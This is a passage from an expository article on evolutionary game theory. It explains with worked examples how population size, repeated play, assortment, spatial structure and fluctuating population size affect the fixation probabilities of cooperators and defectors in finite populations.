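The positive number in each expression is what a player gains by using A, and the negative term is the effect of helping a competitor. The difference becomes positive at N = 22 when B is rare and at N = 102 when A is rare. In between, A earns more only if it is common enough. With fitness equal to payoff, Taylor and colleagues find the following ranges:

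| Population size | Type that earns more in every mixed population | Fixation probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | B | ρ_A < 1/N < ρ_B |
| 22 to 30 | Neither | ρ_A < 1/N < ρ_B |
| 31 to 50 | Neither | Both below 1/N |
| 51 to 101 | Neither | ρ_B < 1/N < ρ_A |
| 102 or more | A | ρ_B < 1/N < ρ_A |

For N = 10, the exact Moran formula gives ρ_A = 0.057 and ρ_B = 0.134. A single B is therefore more than twice as likely to take over the population as a single A, even though A is always the better reply. Selection opposes A replacing B up to N = 50, or up to N = 44 under weak selection.

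Chalub and Souza call a strategy "insuperable" if its user never earns less than its opponent. In a game with two strategies, this depends only on the payoffs when the two meet. B is insuperable here because it earns 3 against A, while A earns 1.02. Chalub and Souza prove that in games with positive payoffs, where one strategy is dominant and the other is strictly insuperable, the insuperable strategy has the advantage below one critical population size and the dominant strategy has it above another. Their general bounds for this game are 21 and 105, close to the exact values in the table.

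In the Prisoner's Dilemma, population size changes the strength of selection but does not reverse its direction, because defectors have two advantages. A defector earns more than a cooperator would against the same partner, and it also earns more than the cooperator when the two meet.

### A proof for any selection intensity

The comparison of shared partners works for every Prisoner's Dilemma. In a population with i cooperators, a cooperator and a defector have i − 1 cooperators and N − i − 1 defectors as shared partners. The difference in their total payoffs is therefore

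(N − 1)(π_D − π_C) = (i − 1)(T − R) + (N − i − 1)(P − S) + (T − S)

The first two terms cannot be negative, and the last is positive because T > S. Defectors therefore earn more than cooperators in every mixed population. Since fitness increases with payoff, they also have higher fitness for every permitted w above zero.

The expected number of cooperators therefore falls in every step that starts from a mixed population. In both the Wright–Fisher and Moran processes, the exact expected change has the same sign as f_C − f_D, whether or not w is small.

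The optional stopping theorem connects these expected changes to fixation. It implies that a gambler in an unfavourable game cannot expect a profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop, if their money must stay between fixed limits and the game is certain to end. Here the number of cooperators corresponds to the money, and the game ends when that number reaches 0 or N.

Suppose that the population starts with one cooperator. The expected number is already below 1 after the first step and cannot rise later. In the end it equals N with probability ρ_C and 0 otherwise, so

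Nρ_C < 1, and therefore ρ_C < 1/N

If the population starts with one defector, there are N − 1 cooperators. At the end there are N cooperators with probability 1 − ρ_D and none otherwise. Hence

N(1 − ρ_D) < N − 1, and therefore ρ_D > 1/N

By the same reasoning, cooperators starting from i individuals take over with probability below i/N. The summed-change identity gives the same inequalities because every term in its sum is negative.

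Chumley and colleagues prove this principle for any process that stops at 0 and N and can reach every other state from each mixed state. If the expected change in a type's number is never negative, its fixation probability from i individuals is at least i/N. The probability is greater than i/N if the expected change is positive in at least one state. The proof allows steps of any size, so it also covers the Wright–Fisher process.

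The condition on the expected change is sufficient but not necessary. In Taylor and colleagues' game with N = 60, the number of A players tends to fall when A is rare and rise when A is common. A's fixation probability is still above 1/N, because the gains outweigh the losses. When the sign of the payoff difference changes like this, we need the fixation formulas to decide the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the sign is the same for every mix of cooperators and defectors, so the inequalities follow without those formulas.

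### What weak selection adds

The proof gives the same inequalities at every permitted w. When selection is weak, a formula simple enough to calculate by hand also estimates how far the fixation probabilities lie from 1/N.

It also shows the separate effects of b and c, which the inequalities alone do not. In the worked example, doubling c raises the Moran deviation from 0.006 to 0.0105, while doubling b raises it only to 0.0075.

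Increasing w always strengthens the defectors' advantage in the Moran process because it raises every ratio f_D/f_C, which lowers ρ_C and raises ρ_D. Chumley and colleagues prove a similar result for the Wright–Fisher process with linear fitness and positive payoffs, where the dominant strategy's fixation probability rises with w. It also rises with that strategy's payoffs and falls as its competitor's payoffs increase. In a population of two, however, the payoffs for meeting one's own type have no effect, since those meetings cannot happen while both types are present.

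### How often the population defects in the long run

If mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends nearly all its time in the two uniform states.

In an all-defector population, an average of 1/ρ_C cooperator mutants must appear before one takes over. In an all-cooperator population, an average of 1/ρ_D defector mutants is enough. Traulsen and Hauert explain the resulting preference for one state by the number of invasion attempts it takes to leave the other. The long-run share of time spent in the all-defector state is therefore

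ρ_D/(ρ_C + ρ_D)

Cooney and colleagues credit this result to Fudenberg and Imhof in 2006. For the Moran process with exponential fitness, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, we get:

| N | Cooperator mutants per takeover | Defector mutants per takeover | Time spent all-defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 53.0% |
| 100 | 174 | 63 | 73.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.25 million | 100 | 99.996% |

In a population of ten, selection barely changes the equal shares we would see without it. In a population of 1,000, nearly every cooperator mutant's lineage dies out, but the lineage of about one defector mutant in 100 takes over.

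The shares depend only on the ratio ρ_D/ρ_C, which is exp(w[c(N − 1) + b]) in this case. When the exponent is small, the all-defector share is approximately

1/2 + w[c(N − 1) + b]/4

For N = 10 this gives 0.53. The exponent is twice as large in Kimura's formula for the Wright–Fisher process, so the population consists entirely of defectors about 56 per cent of the time for N = 10 and 88.5 per cent for N = 100.

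The longer a mutant's lineage takes to fix or disappear, the rarer mutation must be. In a Moran population of ten, this takes about 28 steps near neutrality, so if one birth in 10,000 produces a mutant, both types are present only about 0.3 per cent of the time. *The Inherent Randomness of Evolving Populations* (2013) finds that a Prisoner's Dilemma population stays close to one uniform state when mutation is rare, but that both types persist at higher rates.

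The rare-mutation method also applies to more than two strategies. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, use it to compare eight strategies in a population of 100. They calculate the fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies and use these as the chances of moving between uniform populations. They note that the approximation remains useful even when mutations are not vanishingly rare.

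Small population size can have a strong effect in the long run. In the game where A always earns more than B against the same partner, a population of ten with fitness equal to payoff spends 70 per cent of its time using B. Taylor and colleagues report from a companion analysis that small populations can spend almost all their time using a "spiteful" strategy that, like B, always earns less against the same partner.

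### Why higher group payoffs do not help cooperators

In the worked example, a single cooperator still takes over the population about 9.4 per cent of the time. The population then stays all-cooperator until a defector mutant takes over.

Everyone is better off during these periods. In the donation game, the average payoff of the whole population is

(b − c)i/N

so it rises from 0 when nobody cooperates to 2 when everyone does. Each replacement of a cooperator by a defector lowers the average by 0.2 when N = 10. The new defector still earns more than the remaining cooperators, so selection favours the change.

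Selection acts only when both types are present, and cooperators then always have the lower payoff. The higher average payoff of an all-cooperator population gives cooperation no advantage. Population size is fixed, so an all-cooperator population does not produce more survivors than an all-defector population, and the two do not compete with each other.

Without selection, equal mutation rates would make the long-run average payoff 1, halfway between the payoffs of the two uniform states. At w = 0.01, selection reduces this average to 0.94 for N = 10, 0.53 for N = 100 and about 0.0001 for N = 1,000.

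## Which assumptions the result depends on

Selection favours defectors in the donation game because a defector earns more than a cooperator in every mixed population. To see what this depends on, we can change one assumption at a time and recompute the sign of the payoff difference π_C − π_D. Unless stated otherwise, b = 3, c = 1, N = 10 and w = 0.01, and the population follows the Moran process.

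### Repeated games

In a single game, a cooperator cannot respond to what its partner does. Suppose instead that each pair plays n rounds on average, and that the two types are tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player makes one donation in the first round and none after that. The payoffs for the whole game are:

| Payoff to the player on the left | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner defects |
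|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2n | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

If n is above 1.5, tit-for-tat earns more against tit-for-tat than a defector does. The game is then a coordination game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

With ten rounds and i tit-for-tat players, a tit-for-tat player's payoff exceeds a defector's by 2i − 10/3. A lone tit-for-tat player is 4/3 behind, the same as a lone cooperator in the single game, because both donate and receive nothing. But with two tit-for-tat players, each is 2/3 ahead of the defectors, and with nine, each is 14.7 ahead. With exponential fitness, the exact fixation probability is 0.117 for tit-for-tat and 0.064 for defection, so all three tests now favour the cooperative strategy.

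For general payoffs, weak selection in a large population gives ρ_C > 1/N if the coefficient α is positive, or

R + 2S > T + 2P

which we can rearrange to

R − T > 2(P − S)

In a coordination game both differences are positive. The two types earn the same at the frequency x* where x*(R − T) = (1 − x*)(P − S), which gives

x* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

If R − T is more than twice P − S, the denominator of x* is more than three times its numerator, so x* is below 1/3. According to the one-third law, a strategy in a large population under weak selection has a fixation probability above 1/N if it starts to earn more than its competitor before it makes up a third of the population.

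Dividing both sides of the condition R + 2S > T + 2P by 3 gives the average payoffs of a cooperator (left) and a defector (right) when a third of their partners are cooperators. Traulsen and Hauert explain that an invader meets its own type in a third of its interactions on average during the invasion. Weighting by N − i, as the first-order formula does, also gives an average mutant share of about a third in a large population.

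The threshold can differ when individuals carry two copies of each gene, because the share of individuals using a strategy then differs from the frequency of its gene. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger's general formula gives the same thresholds that Hashimoto and Aihara found in 2009, 2/5 for a dominant mutant gene and 3/10 for a recessive one.

In a small population we need the full condition αN > β. For tit-for-tat against unconditional defection, Nowak and colleagues write it as

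n(R − P)(N − 2) > T(N + 1) − S(2N − 1) + P(N − 2)

where the four letters now stand for the payoffs of a single round. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this becomes

n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4)

This gives the familiar thresholds of 10.5 rounds for N = 3, 6.75 for N = 4 and 3 for a very large population. For N = 2, no number of rounds is enough, because the lone tit-for-tat player never meets another. In a very large population, tit-for-tat is the best reply to itself once there are two rounds, but its fixation probability is below 1/N until there are three. With the donation payoffs, the thresholds are 3.25 rounds for N = 10 and 2.5 for a very large population.

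Unconditional defection is evolutionarily stable against tit-for-tat in the traditional sense for any number of rounds, because a few tit-for-tat players in an infinite population always earn less than the defectors. Nowak and colleagues propose a stricter definition for finite populations, which requires a lone mutant to have lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. In the ten-round example, defection meets the first requirement but not the second.

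The first requirement alone does little to prevent a mutant from taking over. Nowak and colleagues consider an extreme game in which mutants earn an enormous payoff from each other and residents earn nothing from mutants. A lone mutant still earns less than the residents, but under very weak selection it takes over with probability 1/2, even in a large population, because it only has to reproduce once before it dies.

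### Assortment

A cooperator can also do better if it meets other cooperators more often than chance would allow. Cooney and colleagues use a model that Grafen introduced in 1979, in which each individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. The random partner may be the individual itself. In the donation game the average payoffs are

π_C = rb + (1 − r)bi/N − c

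π_D = (1 − r)bi/N

The benefits from random partners cancel, leaving

π_C − π_D = rb − c

Selection therefore favours cooperators when rb exceeds c. This is Hamilton's rule with r as relatedness. Because the difference is the same for every i, all three tests change at the same value, r = c/b, which is 1/3 in the worked example. At r = 0.5, ρ_C is 0.1023 and ρ_D is 0.0978. The threshold does not depend on the strength of selection, since with exponential fitness

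ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(w(N − 1)(rb − c))

If the random partner must be someone else, the disadvantage of helping competitors returns and the payoff difference becomes

π_C − π_D = rb − c − (1 − r)b/(N − 1)

For N = 10, r must then exceed 0.4 instead of 1/3.

When there is only one cooperator, the model does not specify who its partner of the same type is. Cooney and colleagues suggest a population divided into nests with rare migration, where r is the frequency of interactions between nest-mates. A mutant's offspring then soon become partners of its own type, but the first mutant has none at first.

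In other games, the results of the three tests can change at different values of r. Under weak selection in a large population, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, ρ_C exceeds 1/N when r is above 0.40, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D above 0.43, and ρ_D falls below 1/N above 0.45. Cooperators' payoff deficit is smallest when they are rare, so they need less assortment to invade than to resist invasion.

Cooney and colleagues prove that more assortment raises ρ_C/ρ_D at any selection strength if and only if R + T > S + P, which holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma. In some other cooperative games, assortment raises the ratio but makes cooperators less likely to increase in some mixed populations.

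### A share in one's own contribution

In the donation game, a cooperator never benefits from its own gift. Pires and Broom compare two group games that differ in this respect. Each of N individuals independently visits one of M sites, all equally likely, and everyone at a site forms a group. The mean number of individuals per site is Q = N/M. A contributor gives up K to produce a reward V. In the first game, the other group members share V equally, and in the second, the contributor also receives an equal share.

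When the contributor receives no share, the result is the same as in the donation game. Let a be the probability that a contributor has company. On average it gives away aV, and each of the N − 1 others expects an equal part of this, so

π_C − π_D = −K − aV/(N − 1)

This is −Δ with c = K and b = aV. It is negative for any positive reward and cost, so selection never favours contributors.

Now suppose that the contributor keeps an equal share. If its group has G members including itself, it recovers V/G of its own contribution. Let s be the average of 1/G. The contributor then keeps sV on average, and the others together receive (1 − s)V, so

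π_C − π_D = sV − K − (1 − s)V/(N − 1)

In a large population the last term disappears, and contributors earn more if V/K exceeds 1/s. To find s, we use the fact that the number of others at the contributor's site then follows a Poisson distribution with mean Q. Averaging 1/(j + 1) over the number j of others gives

s = (1 − exp(−Q))/Q

so selection favours contributors when

V/K > Q/(1 − exp(−Q))

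Pires and Broom give this threshold in their table of weak-selection conditions, but their table comparing average payoffs omits the Q from the numerator. The version with the Q follows from the payoffs. Without it, the threshold would fall towards 1 as sites became more crowded, even though a contributor's share of its own reward shrinks to about V/Q.

For a population of ten on five sites with V = 3 and K = 1, the payoff difference is −1.29 if contributors receive no share of their own contribution and +0.15 if they do. Including that share raises the fixation probability of a lone contributor from 0.0942 to 0.1007.

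Within any group, a defector earns K more than a contributor. Contributors can still do better on average because each always has at least one contributor in its group, itself. In a large population the payoff difference is sV − K, which has the same form as rb − c. But when V/K is above the threshold, contributing raises an individual's own expected payoff, so there is no longer much of a dilemma. Pires and Broom make a similar point about groups small enough for V/G to exceed K.

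They also compare the volunteer's dilemma with the snowdrift game, which is the same except that the cooperators in a group split the cost K between them. The table gives the reward-to-cost ratios that V/K must exceed in a large population under weak selection:

| Game | ρ_C > 1/N, Q = 1 | ρ_D < 1/N, Q = 1 | ρ_C > 1/N, Q = 3 | ρ_D < 1/N, Q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, no own share | Never | Never | Never | Never |
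| Shared reward, with own share | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 1.36 | 1.89 | 2.20 | 5.62 |
| Snowdrift game | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 2.56 |

Crowding raises every threshold. It has the largest effect on volunteers' ability to resist defectors, because a defector in a crowded population of volunteers nearly always receives the reward without volunteering.

### Spatial structure

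On a regular graph, each individual has the same number of neighbours, k, and interacts and competes only locally. Under death–birth updating, where neighbours compete to fill a random vacancy, the first-order formula is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)]

If k is less than N/2, the expression in square brackets is positive when

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

For the worked example, this gives:

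| Neighbours k | Critical b/c | ρ_C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.1005 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0980 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0968 |
| 5 | None | 0.0960 |
| 9 | −9 | 0.0947 |

On a complete graph, k = N − 1 and N/k − 2 = −(N − 2)/(N − 1). This gives the well-mixed critical ratio of −(N − 1), which no positive benefit can satisfy. Selection already cannot favour cooperation when everyone has half the population as neighbours, because the coefficient of b is then zero. With more neighbours than that, a larger benefit makes cooperators less likely to take over.

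As N grows with k fixed, the critical ratio approaches k. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* traces the rule b/c > k to a method called pair approximation, which assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles of mutual neighbours. Under weak selection, local clusters form much faster than the overall frequency x of cooperators changes. The probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates soon becomes

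x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

This is the same as in the assortment model with r = 1/(k − 1).

We can use this to derive the rule. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place next to both of them. The individual that died there had treated both alike, so its donations cancel. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator than the defector. It therefore receives one extra benefit b but bears the cost c for each of its k neighbours, which gives the condition b > kc.

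The same reasoning shows why the update rule matters. If a cooperator competes directly with a neighbouring defector, as in pairwise comparison, it also gives b to that defector. This cancels the extra benefit and leaves the cooperator behind by kc. Clustering is therefore not enough to favour cooperation when neighbours are also direct competitors.

Pires and Broom find a similar difference between update rules in populations divided into nearly isolated communities. In the game without an own share, cooperation can evolve under two of their six rules, death–birth with selection on birth and birth–death with selection on death. Their condition for communities of size Q is the regular-graph threshold with k = Q − 1 neighbours and V/K in place of b/c. For a population of twelve, V/K must exceed 1 in communities of two and 2.5 in communities of three.

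In general games on large regular graphs, the test against 1/N and the comparison of the two fixation probabilities lead to separate conditions. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, set R = 1 and P = 0 and derive

ρ_C > 1/N if 3k > (2k² − 2k − 1)(P − S) + (k² − k + 1)(T − R)

ρ_C > ρ_D if (P − S) + (T − R) < 2/(k − 1)

In the donation game, both conditions reduce to b/c > k. But with three neighbours, S = −0.2 and T = 1.9, only the first holds. Weak selection then favours cooperators replacing defectors, but it favours the reverse replacement even more. Pi and colleagues also let the game between two neighbours change over time for external reasons, such as the seasons, and the conditions then use the long-run averages of P − S and T − R.

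These thresholds apply only to weak selection. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* compares two selection strengths on a 100 × 100 lattice with R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0. At a strength of 0.01, the population behaves almost as if there were no selection and soon consists of one type. At 0.1, both types persist in shifting clusters. The exact method for finite graphs requires a lot of computation when N is large, and the largest population the review found in the literature had about 5,000 individuals.

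### Fluctuating population size

If births and deaths occur separately, the population size fluctuates around a carrying capacity (the number of individuals the environment can support) instead of staying constant.

Fluctuations alone need not help cooperators. Czuppon and Traulsen (2018), in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, model two types with the same birth rates, where a higher payoff means a lower risk of death in competition. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with positive payoffs, their first-order result is

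φ ≈ p + p(1 − p)(1 − P/S)ψ

where φ is the probability that cooperators take over, p is their initial frequency and ψ is a positive number that depends on the initial population size. Since S is below P, cooperators take over less often than neutral mutants would. This holds even though a population of cooperators is larger than a population of defectors.

The sign can change if payoffs have a large effect on the variance in offspring number. Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, study the donation game with an expected B + wπ births per individual and unit of time. The variance is δ₁B + δ₂wπ, so δ₂ measures how much variance each additional expected birth from the game brings with it. If N now denotes the carrying capacity, cooperators take over with probability

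φ ≈ p + wc(δ₂ − N)p(1 − p) / [(δ₁ + 1)B]

Selection favours cooperators if δ₂ exceeds N. When births are random in the ordinary sense, following a Poisson process, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 and defectors have the advantage. The fixation probability of a lone cooperator in a large population then deviates from 1/N by −(w/B)c/2, which matches the Moran result with w/B as the selection intensity.

Variance in the number of defectors can help cooperators. Suppose there are 50 cooperators and the number of defectors is equally likely to be 40 or 60. The share of cooperators is then 55.6 or 45.5 per cent, which averages 50.5 per cent, whereas it would be 50 per cent if the number of defectors stayed at its average of 50. Fluctuations in the number of cooperators have the opposite effect. The two effects cancel if both types fluctuate equally, but defectors earn more and therefore fluctuate more. The change in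 shares remains when the population returns to its carrying capacity.

The condition δ₂ > N is hard to meet. In a population of 100, each additional expected birth from the game must add more than 100 to the variance. Wang and colleagues build such a process by letting individuals with higher payoffs reproduce less often but in much larger litters. They tested it with 50 million simulations for each set of parameters. With a carrying capacity of 100 and equal starting numbers of both types, their formula gives cooperators a fixation probability of 0.4993 for δ₂ = 60 and 0.5007 for δ₂ = 140. The reversal is very small at this selection intensity (w = 0.001).

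Cooperators can also gain an advantage with ordinary random births if they raise the carrying capacity. In *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) study individuals that produce a public good which helps everyone reproduce. Let N_C be the average size of a population of producers and N_D that of a population of non-producers, with N_C larger than N_D. If production does not reduce a producer's own reproduction, a lone producer takes over a population of non-producers with probability 1/N_D, and a lone non-producer takes over a population of producers with probability 1/N_C. These are the neutral probabilities for each population, and the producer's is higher because it enters the smaller population.

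If production lowers the birth rate by a fraction ε, we can write the condition for producers to keep the higher fixation probability as

ε < ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D

where the two population sizes are those without the cost. For populations of 200 and 100, the cost must be below 0.7 per cent of the birth rate. For 20,000 and 10,000 it must be below 0.007 per cent, so the effect matters only in small populations. Constable and colleagues find that dividing a large population into many small patches with very little movement between them doubles the permitted cost, which then depends on the size of a patch instead of the whole population. They consider this plausible for yeast growing on a surface, but not for well-mixed yeast cultures.

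Changes in population size also affect the one-third law. In simulations of a growing population in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection can raise a mutant's fixation probability even when x* is one third or more. Czuppon and Traulsen argue that the law also fails in their model, where a lone mutant in a coordination game always has a fixation probability below the neutral value. Their evidence is less clear because their derivation assumes that x* is close to one half, where the one-third law makes the same prediction.

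Random changes in the environment can also alter the result. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), they can create a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes fixation much slower. Cooperators never make up more than half of this mixture in a large population, but in a small one they can outnumber defectors in the long run, though only if environmental noise combines with the randomness of births and deaths.

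When the population size varies, the share of cooperators does not fully measure their success. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) shows that selection can increase the number of cooperators while reducing their share of the population. Some populations would die out without the public good, so selection for cooperation can be necessary for either type to survive.
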